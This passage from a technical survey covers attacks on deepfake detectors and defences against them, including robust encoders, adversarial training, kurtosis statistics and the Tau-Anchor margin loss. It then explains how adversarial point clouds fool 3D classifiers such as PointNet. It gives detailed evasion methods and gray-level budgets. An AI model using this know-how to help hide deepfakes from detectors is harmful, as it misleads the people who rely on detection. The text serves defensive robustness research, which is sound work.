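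These results also depend on what the attacker knows. The surrogate detectors had ordinary encoders, and Mavali and colleagues describe no attack designed for the robust one. Cakiroglu and colleagues ran such an attack, with full knowledge of the detector, after retraining the same design on video. They also tried Δ-CLIP, a larger encoder whose developers used attacked images throughout pretraining. The table shows the share of fakes flagged on AIGVDBench, which was also the source of the training clips.

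| Encoder | No attack | 2 gray levels | 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 77.6% | 0% | 0% |
| RobustCLIP, 2 gray levels | 77.7% | 38.3% | 14.1% |
| RobustCLIP, 4 gray levels | 78.5% | 58.4% | 33.5% |
| Δ-CLIP | 71.7% | 62.8% | 57.4% |

The protection therefore works, but it weakens as the attack gets stronger. The two RobustCLIP encoders do not worsen detection without an attack in these tests, although they do in the image tests.

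Δ-CLIP reduced accuracy more, mainly on unfamiliar material. On the political clips of CivicBench, the detector built on it flagged only 18.2% of unattacked fakes, half as many as the detector built on ordinary CLIP. At the threshold set during training, it also flagged 35.1% of real clips, including 91.5% of those from the US State Department. An encoder trained to ignore small changes might also lose some of the faint traces a detector needs, but this isn't inevitable, since both RobustCLIP versions did slightly better than ordinary CLIP on the same clips.

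### Adversarial training on familiar and unfamiliar data

A developer can also train the detector itself on attacked images. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* compares eleven ways of doing this on five detectors of manipulated faces. The researchers trained every detector on FaceForensics++, which contains fakes made by four methods, and tested it on both that dataset and Celeb-DF, whose fakes were made with a different face-swapping method. Attacked images made up a fifth of the training data. The attacks included PGD, the fast gradient sign method and FPBA, which combines changes to pixels and frequencies. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 9 gray levels.

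The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the three attacks. This share includes images they would have misclassified without an attack. "Same" and "different" indicate whether the attack was computed on the target's architecture.

| Attacked images used in training | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, different | Celeb-DF, same | Celeb-DF, different |
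|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD on several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |

On familiar data, every kind of adversarial training helped. Training on attacks computed on several architectures was particularly useful when the attacker's surrogate model differed from the target detector. On Celeb-DF, most differences were small, but training with the fast gradient sign method made the detectors clearly worse.

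The smaller differences on Celeb-DF are hard to interpret because the study's two measures give conflicting results. Errors on PGD-trained detectors rose from 53.0% to 58.4% when the attack used the same architecture, yet the study also reported an improvement, with an average relative reduction in errors of 10.3%. For FPBA, the first measure shows an improvement and the second shows harm. Only the fast gradient sign method caused substantial harm on both measures.

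Without an attack, adversarial training left the AUROC on FaceForensics++ between 0.943 and 0.955, compared with 0.954 before, and raised it on Celeb-DF from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. A loss of ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't explain the harm. The detectors became better at recognising unfamiliar fakes, but not reliably better at withstanding attacks.

Even the gains on familiar data may be overstated. The researchers computed all the test attacks on the original, undefended detectors, so the results don't show how well the retrained detectors would withstand attacks computed from their own gradients. The researchers also added a fixed set of attacked images to the training data, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues computes new attacks against the current network at every training step.

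Vagadiya, Sen and colleagues (2026) train a face detector with PGD attacks. The detector splits each image into frequency bands and analyses each band with a separate network. They also penalise differences between the features of clean and attacked images. In preliminary experiments, recall and AUROC improved under attack and across datasets. The improvement across datasets is compatible with the results on Celeb-DF, where AUROC on unattacked images also rose.

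Some methods called "adversarial training" have a different purpose. In *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) train a video detector to rely less on patterns specific to particular generators. During training, they alter the internal features that help identify the generator but matter less for distinguishing real from fake. The resulting detector, FORGE, reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms) of 92.6 on 29 test sets it had not trained on, 5.3 points above the best of eight other detectors. Its robustness tests used masking, cropping and missing frames, so they don't show whether it would withstand PGD.

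### Statistics that attackers may overlook

An attacker can adapt to adversarial training by computing new attacks on a surrogate detector trained the same way. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, therefore looked for properties of fakes that attacks leave unchanged. They mainly wanted to defend against the attack of Abdullah and colleagues, which redraws a face with a retrained generator and adds no noise to the finished image.

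The redrawn face can still have the peaks that many generators leave in the frequency spectrum. Shahjahan and colleagues look for them with kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For frequency coefficients *c* with mean μ, it is

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(c-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(c-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

If half of 1,000 coefficients are 1 and the other half are −1, their variance and kurtosis are both 1. Changing one coefficient to 10 and another to −10 raises the variance by only 20%, but it raises the kurtosis to 14.6. An attack that keeps the mean and variance close to those of real photographs can therefore leave such peaks detectable.

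The full defence combines this statistic with the mean, variance and skewness (a measure of asymmetry). It also gives the detector a copy of the image with its patches shuffled and rotated, which hides what the picture shows, and a noise residual, the part of the image that a denoising network removes. Shahjahan and colleagues added the defence to D³, an image detector unrelated to the video detector D3. On one set of attacked images, D³'s accuracy rose from 81.9% to 97.2%.

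Adding parts of the defence to five older detectors made all of them more resistant to the attack. The attack cut the true-positive rate of a detector based on frequency coefficients by 88.4% without the new statistics, but by only 9.8% with them. The smallest improvement was in a detector that already examined small patches, where the cut shrank from 72.8% to 58.6%.

Part of the gain on D³ may come from its training data. Shahjahan and colleagues compared the published version with a retrained one that had seen unattacked images from StyleCLIP, the face-editing system that the attack uses. Their ablation, which changes one part of the design at a time, suggests that the choice of statistics also contributes. Accuracy rose from 79.6% with statistics only up to the third order to 97.2% with the fourth added.

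Kurtosis itself may not have caused this jump. As the paper describes it, the modified D³ computes the four statistics for each feature over only three values, one for each version of the image after a frequency transform. For any three numbers that aren't all equal, the formula above gives a kurtosis of exactly 1.5, so it would carry no information about the image. Either the code differs from this description or the improvement has another cause. The modified older detectors don't have this problem because they compute the statistics over many frequency coefficients.

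An attacker who knows about kurtosis can also try to make a fake's kurtosis match that of real photographs. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues did this separately for different frequency bands, and the recall of their improved frequency detector fell by about 30%. They mostly left out attacks that add noise, arguing that these degrade the image more. On the *RAID* images, the defence raised D³'s average precision (how well it ranks fakes above real images) only from 0.857 to 0.873.

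Cakiroglu and colleagues then tested the defence on video. The published code includes no trained weights, so they retrained the part that combines the features. On CivicBench, the detector flagged 23.3% of fakes without an attack, 2.3% after an attack of 1 gray level, and none after an attack of 2 gray levels. When real clips were attacked to make them look fake, the detector flagged 91% of them at 1 gray level.

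The change from images to video explains some of the gap between these results and the published ones, but not the collapse in detection under attack. Political clips were unfamiliar to the detector, and it missed most of the fakes before any attack. On AIGVDBench, it flagged every unattacked fake, so it had learned to detect those videos, but it flagged none after an attack of 2 gray levels.

The difference between the attacks is a better explanation. Abdullah and colleagues' attack relies on surrogates, whereas Cakiroglu and colleagues computed gradients through the whole detector, including its statistics. The published results can therefore be correct for the attack they cover but provide little evidence about an attacker who has the model.

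The statistics may even make a direct attack easier. The noise branch multiplies four copies of the residual, so increasing a residual value by 10% increases the product by 46%. The detector is also sensitive to rounding errors. Its verdicts on 5 of 100 clips differed between two types of graphics processor, although the attacks worked on both.

### How Tau-Anchor trains for its threshold

Cakiroglu and colleagues' detector, Tau-Anchor, combines a robust encoder, Δ-CLIP, with adversarial training. It passes 11 frames of a clip through the encoder, averages their features and computes a linear score. Training adjusts only the last four of the encoder's 32 blocks and the final layers, so most of the encoder keeps the robustness it learned in pretraining.

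Each training step first changes every pixel value at random by up to 4 gray levels. One gradient step then pushes fakes towards "real" and real clips towards "fake", which prepares the detector for both evasion and framing. The detector trains on the clean and attacked clips together, and the loss penalizes moving the features of clean clips far from those of the original encoder.

The unusual part is an extra loss for attacked fakes. The ordinary loss mainly pushes up fakes whose linear score is below 0. Its push on a fake with an attacked score of 3 is only about a tenth as strong as on one with a score of 0. If the operator's threshold is near 3 because false alarms must be rare, the ordinary loss largely ignores fakes that are about to slip below it. Tau-Anchor adds

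$$L_\rho = \gamma \ln\left(1 + e^{(\kappa - \rho)/\kappa}\right)$$

Here ρ is the fake's margin (its distance above the threshold) after the attack, κ is the margin that training aims for, and γ is the weight of this loss. The push is 73% of its maximum at the threshold, 50% when the margin reaches κ and 12% at three times κ, so it concentrates on fakes that an attack would hide or nearly hide. Every 100 steps, the program re-estimates the threshold as the score that 5% of real training clips exceed.

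Tau-Anchor flagged 77.9% of the fakes in CivicBench without an attack, 73.1% after an attack of 1 gray level, 66.8% at 2 and 58.5% at 4. None of the other published detectors tested flagged more than 28.9% at 2 gray levels. Much of this lead comes from Tau-Anchor's higher accuracy without an attack. Of the fakes that each detector flagged before the attack, Tau-Anchor still flagged 85.8% at 2 gray levels, compared with 73.4% for the best of the others.

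Altering real clips to get them flagged as fake had a moderate effect. Tau-Anchor flagged 8% of the real clips in the attack set before they were altered, 14% after an attack of 2 gray levels and 22% after an attack of 4.

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested their defence, Tau-Anchor, against APGD and Square, which are stronger attacks than PGD. Among 196 attacked political fakes, these produced only one evasion that PGD had missed. Because Tau-Anchor averages over frames, they also tried concentrating larger changes on three frames, but this hid only 8% of fakes on AIGVDBench, even at 32 gray levels. These are serious adaptive tests, but the developers ran them on their own defence, and earlier defences tested this way have failed when outsiders attacked them.

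### How close plain adversarial training comes

The ablations show which parts of the method matter. "Plain adversarial training" in the table uses the ordinary loss but keeps the same encoder, fine-tuning, attacks on both classes and weight averaging during training. The attack tests used a subset of the clips, so Tau-Anchor's figures differ slightly from those above.

| Version | Fakes flagged, no attack | Fakes flagged, 2 gray levels | Fakes flagged, 4 gray levels | Real clips flagged under framing, 4 gray levels |
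|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 69.2% | 59.3% | 21.1% |
| Without the margin loss | 75.7% | 67.3% | 54.6% | 25.7% |
| Plain adversarial training | 74.7% | 69.1% | 55.1% | 23.9% |
| Attacks on fakes only | 78.5% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 26.6% |
| Without weight averaging | 75.1% | 67.1% | 61.0% | 28.4% |
| Without fine-tuning | 18.2% | 13.4% | 10.8% | 10.1% |

Fine-tuning contributes by far the most. On AIGVDBench, it increased the typical fake's margin about twelvefold, but it increased the attack's reach (how far the attack can move the score) by nearly as much, so hiding a typical flagged fake still took an attack of about 10 gray levels. On this benchmark, fine-tuning mainly let the detector recognise more fakes while keeping the encoder's existing resistance.

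Plain adversarial training performs the same as Tau-Anchor against changes of 2 gray levels, but at 4 it lost 10.6 percentage points more of the fakes that both detectors had flagged. The margin loss makes fakes close to the threshold harder to hide. Among the fakes that Tau-Anchor flagged both with and without this loss, the easiest tenth to hide needed changes of up to 1.9 gray levels without it and up to 3.0 with it, but the median change needed rose only from 7.6 to 7.7.

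The gain at 4 gray levels held up when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained each version three times. On average, Tau-Anchor still flagged 74% of the attacked fakes, compared with 67% without the margin loss and 65% for plain adversarial training. Framing succeeded 23.5% of the time against both Tau-Anchor and plain adversarial training.

These differences don't carry over to every dataset. On AIGVDBench, Tau-Anchor and plain adversarial training performed about equally at every budget. Changing the training data made a larger difference than changing the loss. After training on GenVidBench, whose generators date from 2023, Tau-Anchor flagged only 29.9% of unattacked fakes in CivicBench. Its AUROC was 0.791, slightly lower than the 0.806 for plain adversarial training without weight averaging.

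Detectors still have trouble with unfamiliar footage, even with newer training data. On official statements from the DF26 dataset, Tau-Anchor's AUROC against text-to-video fakes was 0.715 without an attack, and it fell to 0.596 when the test included fakes that animate the first frame of a real clip. Resistance to attacks is of limited use if a detector misses many ordinary fakes.

### Is there a theoretical limit?

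Better training might help only up to a point. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* that there is a trade-off between a detector's reliability and its robustness, and that it worsens as generated images become more similar to real ones.

A simplified version of the argument, rather than their exact theorem, pairs each fake with a photograph that someone could have taken. The pairing has to use photographs in proportion to how common they are. Let *p* be the share of fakes whose partner lies within the attacker's budget ε. The attacker can turn such a fake into its partner, so the fake stays flagged only if the detector would also flag the partner, which is a false alarm. Close pairs can therefore add no more than the false-alarm rate to the share of fakes that survive an attack, and the remaining fakes can add at most 1 − *p*:

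$$\mathrm{TPR}_\varepsilon \le \mathrm{FPR} + (1-p)$$

Here TPR<sub>ε</sub> is the true-positive rate under the best possible attack, and FPR is the false-alarm rate. With 5% false alarms, a detector under that attack can flag at most 65% of fakes if 40% of them have a close partner, and at most 15% if 90% do. No encoder or training method can avoid this limit. A larger attack budget or a better generator lowers the limit by increasing *p*.

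The argument applies only if fakes are that close to possible photographs, measured by the same distance as the budget. A picture can look completely realistic and still contain traces that take more than a few gray levels to remove. Tau-Anchor's results suggest that this is often true of current video. If its 66.8% detection rate at 2 gray levels and 5% false alarms held against the best possible attack, no more than 38% of those fakes could have a real counterpart within 2 gray levels. The true share could be higher, because a stronger attack might hide more fakes.

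Most published detectors fail at 1 gray level mainly because of how they process the video, not because of the limit. Tau-Anchor still flagged most of the same fakes at that budget. Defences can keep improving until generators leave much fainter traces.

The bound also assumes that the detector judges each item on its own. An operator who sees many uploads from the same account can combine weak results. Suppose a detector flags 10% of attacked fakes and 5% of real photographs, and its errors are independent. If the operator investigates every account with at least 10 flagged images out of 100, they will investigate about 55% of the accounts that post only fakes and 3% of those that post only real photographs.

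## How does a network read a point cloud, and what can an attacker change?

The points in a cloud have no particular order, so a classifier has to give the same answer whatever order a file lists them in. PointNet, the first widely used network to work directly on points, solves this in a way that makes its answer depend on only some of the points.

### Where point clouds come from

A LiDAR scanner measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and a depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect records a distance for each pixel. Software turns these distances into 3D coordinates. Both sensors capture only the surfaces that face them, so a single scan of a chair lacks its far side. Researchers often avoid this problem by sampling points from computer-aided design (CAD) models, which describe an object's whole surface.

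The most common test set, ModelNet40, consists of such models. It is part of ModelNet, which Wu, Song and colleagues assembled from online collections for *3D ShapeNets* (2014). Paid workers checked the labels, and the team removed stray objects by hand. ModelNet40 has 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing, in 40 categories. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from each model and scale the cloud to fit inside a ball of radius 1. The distances below use this scale.

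The categories differ in size and are sometimes hard to tell apart. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, count about 900 chairs but less than a tenth as many bowls, and they note that vases resemble flower pots and desks resemble tables. If any wrong label counts as a success, an attack can succeed by getting a vase labeled "flower pot", a mistake a person might also make.

ShapeNet is a larger collection of CAD models. At its release, it had more than 3 million indexed models, 220,000 of them sorted into categories (Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2015, *ShapeNet*). Researchers mostly use a subset of about 51,000 models. Much of ShapeNet comes from the same two online sources as ModelNet, so good results on both don't show that a classifier works on real scans.

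Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built the ScanObjectNN benchmark from scans of indoor scenes. It has 2,902 objects in 15 categories, with holes, noise and bits of background. In the hardest version, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the box that cuts each object out of its scene, so a cloud may lack half of its object and include part of the furniture beside it. Later work uses this version most often, according to *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025).

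Six classifiers trained on ModelNet40 were 89% to 93% accurate on that dataset, but only 31% to 49% accurate on scanned objects without background and 25% to 37% accurate on the hardest version of the scans. Training on the scans themselves raised accuracy on the hardest version to between 63% and 79%. A classifier that resists attacks on ModelNet40 may therefore still fail on an unaltered scan.

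### PointNet and its critical points

In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) first tried feeding all the coordinates to an ordinary network as one long list, but it reached only 24% accuracy on ModelNet40. PointNet itself uses a different design.

1. It runs the coordinates of each point through the same small network, *h*, which returns *K* numbers called features. *K* is usually 1,024.
2. For each feature, it keeps the highest value that any point reaches. This step is called max pooling.
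3. It passes the *K* maxima to a second network, γ, which computes a score for each label.

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) = \gamma\left(\max_{i}\, h(x_i)\right)$$

The maximum of a set of numbers doesn't depend on their order, so the network's answer doesn't depend on the order of the points. Suppose a cloud has three points and the network computes two features.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
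| A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The second network receives only 0.7 and 0.9. Points A and B supply these values, and Qi and colleagues call such points critical. Deleting C does not change the values. Moving C or adding more points does not change them either, as long as the features of those points do not exceed 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. Two clouds can therefore look quite different and still get exactly the same scores.

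Each of PointNet's *K* features needs only one point to supply its maximum, so at most *K* points, called critical points, determine the answer. With 1,024 features and 1,024 points, every point could be critical, but pictures of the critical points show that they roughly trace the object's skeleton. Removing half of the points at random lowered PointNet's accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points.

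An attacker with the model's weights can compute which points are critical. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) argues that max pooling makes a classifier vulnerable because the classifier depends so heavily on these few points. Max pooling also makes the gradient zero for every point that supplies no maximum, so the first step of a gradient attack moves only critical points. Other points can become critical later, once the moved points no longer supply the highest values.

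The complete PointNet also uses two smaller networks to align the coordinates and the features, which raises accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. These networks use max pooling too, so the points that supply their maxima also influence the answer. In the version without alignment, replacing the main max pooling with average pooling lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 83.8%. The choice of pooling also affects how well adversarial training works.

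### Adding information from neighbouring points

PointNet computes a point's features from that point's coordinates alone, so these features can't show whether the surrounding surface is flat or curved. A successor, PointNet++, applies PointNet to small regions and then combines the results.

DGCNN, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, introduced, compares each point with its 20 nearest neighbours. One layer computes

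$$x_i' = \max_{j \in N(i)} h\big(x_i,\; x_j - x_i\big)$$

where *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours of point *i*. The network *h* receives both the point's own position and the offset to a neighbour, and the layer keeps the highest value of each feature over the neighbours. DGCNN then finds new neighbours for the next layer by comparing features instead of positions. Two legs of a table can become neighbours this way, even though they stand far apart. DGCNN reached 92.9% on ModelNet40, compared with PointNet's 89.2%.

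An attacker can also affect the result through neighbours, because moving one point changes the features of every point that has it as a neighbour. Alonso and colleagues note that even a small shift can change which points are neighbours. The neighbour lists change in jumps, like the motion vectors in a video, and the gradient doesn't reflect those jumps.

Point transformers weight a point's neighbours instead of taking a maximum over them. *Point Transformer* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which each point's new features are a weighted sum over its 16 nearest neighbours. A smaller network computes each neighbour's weight from its position relative to the point and the difference between their features, so a nearby point on a different part of the object can count for less. The full network reached 93.7% accuracy on ModelNet40.

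This network also thins the cloud in four stages, keeping a quarter of the points each time, so that 1,024 points become four. It then averages the features of those four. It chooses which points to keep by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. This covers the object evenly, but also makes a stray point far from the surface likely to be kept.

### Shifting, adding and dropping points

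An attacker can change a cloud in three basic ways:

- **Shifting** moves existing points, so that *x*<sub>i</sub> becomes *x*<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>.
- **Adding** puts new points into the cloud and leaves the original ones in place.
- **Dropping** removes some of the original points.

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) studied moving and adding points, but ruled out dropping them so that the points would still cover the object. Later attacks use all three methods, and some transform the whole cloud with a generative model.

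In PointNet without its alignment networks, adding a point can raise a maximum but not lower it, dropping a point can lower a maximum but not raise it, and shifting a point can do either. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, also consider shifting the most effective move and dropping the least, but they argue that this is because an attack's strength depends on how many points it can adjust.

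### Why a pixel-style budget fits badly

An attacker who only shifts points can use the same kind of limit as for pixels, because each shifted point has a known original. But limiting each coordinate to 0.1 lets a point move 0.1 along an axis and 0.17 diagonally, so the permitted distance depends on how the object is rotated. Limiting the straight-line distance removes this dependence, although a point that leaves the surface is still easier to notice than one that moves the same distance along it.

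Comparing the lists entry by entry can also show a change where there is none. Swapping two adjacent corners of a unit square in the file moves each of those entries by 1, although the cloud is the same. The comparison is undefined when an attacker adds or drops points. Xiang and colleagues add that an attacker can place a new point anywhere in space, which has no equivalent in images and gives the attacker far more options to search.

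### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

Researchers therefore compare each point with the nearest point in the other cloud, wherever it appears in the list. For an original cloud *P* and an altered cloud *P*′, the Chamfer distance in the form that Wen and colleagues use is

$$C(P',P) = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{p'\in P'}\|p-p'\|^2$$

where |*P*| is the number of points in *P*. The first part averages the squared distance from each altered point to the nearest original one, and the second does the same in the other direction. The Hausdorff distance keeps only the worst case:

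$$H(P',P) = \max_{p'\in P'}\,\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|$$

This one-way version measures distance only from the altered cloud to the original. Papers on attacks often use the squared distance, but the unsquared distance is easier to compare with the object's size.

In this example, the original cloud is the four corners of a unit square. If an attacker moves one corner 0.1 out of the plane, its squared distance from its old position is 0.01, and the other three distances are 0. Each average is 0.01 ÷ 4 = 0.0025, so the Chamfer distance, which is their sum, is 0.005. The Hausdorff distance is 0.1. If the attacker instead adds a fifth point 0.5 above a corner, the first average is 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.05, and the second is 0 because every original corner is still there. The table includes these two cases and four others.

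| Change to the square | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| One corner moves 0.1 out of the plane | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| All four corners move 0.1 in the same direction | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Two opposite corners move up by 0.1 and the other two down | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| A fifth point appears 0.5 above a corner | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| A copy of one corner appears in the same place | 0 | 0 |
| One corner disappears | 0.25 | 0 |

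Results from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. Xiang and colleagues use only the first half of the Chamfer distance, which gives 0.0025 for the first row. Naderi and Bajić sum the squared distances instead of averaging them, which gives 0.02. Their printed formula for the Hausdorff distance also measures from the original cloud to the altered one, contrary to their description, so it would give 0 for the added fifth point.

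### What the two distances miss

A single stray point in a large cloud barely changes the Chamfer distance. Adding one point 0.5 away from a cloud of 1,024 points gives a Chamfer distance of about 0.00024, the same as moving every point by only 0.011. The Hausdorff distance has the opposite weakness, because once one point has moved by 0.1, all the others can move just as far without increasing it. When Xiang and colleagues added points to objects, limiting the Chamfer distance led to more obvious outliers, and limiting the Hausdorff distance led to more added points.

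The one-way Hausdorff distance also ignores dropped points, because every remaining point still matches an original. Copies of existing points add nothing to either distance. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) starts its point-adding attacks from such copies, and assumes that they don't affect the classifier either. This is true of PointNet, since repeating a value doesn't change a maximum, but it may not be true of DGCNN or a point transformer, where copies can take up places in a list of nearest neighbours.

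Both distances also fail to distinguish moving the whole square, which leaves its shape intact, from bending it into a saddle. Wen and colleagues explain that faint noise in a photograph disappears among the picture's patterns, but a point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge it mainly by its depth and outline. A few points sticking out make the surface look spiky and are easy for a defender to filter out, so the attacker has two reasons to avoid them.

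### Curvature and neighbour distances

Wen and colleagues therefore add a term that compares the curvature of the two surfaces. For a point *p* with *k* nearest neighbours *q*, they estimate the curvature as

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|},\; n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

where *n*<sub>p</sub> is the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at *p*. On a flat surface, every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so κ is 0. If a point rises 0.1 above a flat surface where its neighbours were 0.05 away, κ jumps to 0.89. The attack penalises the average squared difference between each altered point's κ and that of the nearest original point. For this one spike, the penalty is more than 60 times the spike's contribution to the Chamfer distance.

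An earlier attack by Tsai and colleagues added a different term to the Chamfer distance, one that penalises large average distances between a point and its neighbours. This discourages isolated points, but Wen and colleagues found that the resulting surfaces still looked rugged. A possible reason is that a limit on neighbour distances allows slight roughness that a limit on curvature would penalise. Raising a point by 0.01 in the same flat area increases the distance to its neighbours by only 2%, from 0.050 to 0.051, but increases κ from 0 to 0.2.

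Curvature also can't reveal a point sliding along a flat surface, because κ stays at 0. All of these terms compare points only with their immediate surroundings. *Topo-ADV* (2026) describes an attack that limits the Chamfer distance and the changes in surface direction and curvature, but still alters the shape's topology, such as its holes and separate parts.

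## How are adversarial point clouds made, and how well do they work?

An attacker with full access to an undefended classifier can make it mislabel almost any point cloud. The first papers already showed this. Researchers have since mostly tried to make the changes less noticeable or to fool classifiers whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Attacks that use 3D-printed objects are much less reliable.

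### Shifting and adding points

Xiang and colleagues attacked a PointNet trained on ModelNet40. They took 25 test objects from each of the ten largest categories and tried to make the network label every object as each of the other nine, which gives 2,250 attacks. Each attack minimises

$$\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)^{+} + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

Here *Z*<sub>i</sub> is the network's score for label *i*, *t* is the label the attacker wants, and *D* measures how far the altered cloud *x*′ is from the original. The plus sign means negative values count as zero. If a bottle scores 8 for "bottle" and 3 for "toilet", and the attacker wants "toilet", the first term is 5. It reaches zero once no other label scores higher than "toilet", and after that, the attack only shrinks the change. The attacker tries ten values of λ and keeps the smallest change that works.

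Shifting points succeeded in all 2,250 cases. The size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, averaged 0.30. If all 1,024 points shifted equally, each would move by about 0.0095, or 1% of the radius of the ball that holds the object.

To add points, the attack starts with copies of critical points and moves them using the same kind of optimisation. Copies that barely move don't change the shape, so the attacker can discard them. This attack also succeeded every time, adding an average of 88 points when it limited the Hausdorff distance and 51 when it limited the Chamfer distance.

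Scattered points look like noise, so Xiang and colleagues also tried adding a few compact shapes near the object. They collected critical points from objects of the target category, found where these points bunch together, and placed the shapes there. The shapes were either ball-like clusters of 32 points or 64-point miniature airplanes meant to imitate small drones hovering around the object. The table shows how often the network gave the label the attacker wanted.

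| Added shape | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 78.8% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Airplane | 54.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 99% for all targeted attacks, but most of the rates in this table are lower. A single cluster also had to be large. Its two farthest points were 0.54 apart on average, more than a quarter of the ball's diameter, compared with 0.18 when the attack used three clusters.

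The clouds with shifted points rarely fooled other networks. When any wrong label counts as a success, they fooled PointNet++ 3.9% of the time and DGCNN 1.9%. They fooled even a second PointNet, trained from a different random start, only 5.5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues suggest that 3D networks may have some property that blocks transfer. The method may also be a cause, because it keeps the smallest change that works, so its clouds only just fool the network they were computed on. The three added clusters, a much larger change, fooled the second PointNet 48.3% of the time.

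### Gradient attacks adapted from images

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, adapted the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version. Keeping only the sign of each gradient entry suits pixels, but it lets a point move in few directions, mainly towards the eight corners of a cube. They therefore kept the gradient's direction and limited its length, either for each point or for the whole cloud:

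$$p' = p + \varepsilon\,\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|_2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Here *g* is the gradient for the whole cloud and *g*<sub>p</sub> is the part for point *p*. With a whole-cloud limit of 1, the attack can move all 1,024 points by 0.03 each or four points by 0.5 each, so points with large gradients become outliers. A separate limit on each point prevents this.

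Max pooling leaves some points with no gradient, so the attack does not move them. In the per-point version, one step of length 0.05 changed the whole cloud by 1.2 on average, which is the change that about 580 moving points would produce.

Liu and colleagues attacked only clouds that the network had classified correctly and counted any wrong label as a success. They used the full ModelNet40 and also a subset of 16 categories that are easy to tell apart, such as airplane, guitar and person. The rows in the table use different limits, so the results are best compared across columns within a row.

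| Attack | PointNet, 40 categories | PointNet, 16 categories | PointNet++, 40 categories | PointNet++, 16 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole-cloud limit | 58.8% | 39.8% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| Ten steps, whole-cloud limit | 90.1% | 74.2% | 96.4% | 92.2% |
| Ten steps, per-point limit | 88.1% | 64.5% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Ten steps, points kept on the surface | 26.0% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 4.6% |
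| Large shifts of at most ten points | 56.4% | 40.9% | 9.8% | 2.5% |

Every attack did worse on the 16 distinct categories, and the one that kept points on the object's surface almost never succeeded. Most of its successes on ModelNet40 were therefore probably confusions between similar objects, such as chairs and stools. This attack can change only how densely the points cover each part of the object, because each point must stay inside the small triangle of the computer model it came from. Larger limits raised its success rate on ModelNet40 to no more than 30% to 40%.

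Moving a handful of points a long way worked much better on PointNet than on PointNet++. Liu and colleagues think this is because PointNet++ groups nearby points before combining them, so it can ignore a few that lie far away.

With a higher limit, the attacks also made PointNet give a chosen wrong label, with an average success rate of 79.6% over all pairs of the 16 categories. Of the clouds that fooled one of the two networks, about 30% also fooled the other after a one-step attack, but only 10% to 15% did after a ten-step attack. The longer attack transfers less well because it fits its surrogate network too closely, as it does with images.

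Researchers are still refining gradient attacks. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) proposes giving the gradients different weights, adapting the step size and splitting the cloud into random parts.

### Dropping the most influential points

A gradient shows the effect of moving a point slightly, so it can't directly show the effect of deleting one. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) therefore treat deleting a point as moving it to the centre of the object, where it carries little information about the shape. To test this, they deleted 100 points from each of thousands of clouds and, in a second copy of each cloud, moved the same points to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label more than 95% of the time.

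They score each point by how much the loss would rise if the point moved inwards:

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2}$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the point's distance from the centre. The squared distance favours the outer points. At the same gradient, a point 0.8 from the centre scores 16 times as high as one at 0.2. The attack removes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores for the rest and repeats, since the importance of a point depends on which others are left.

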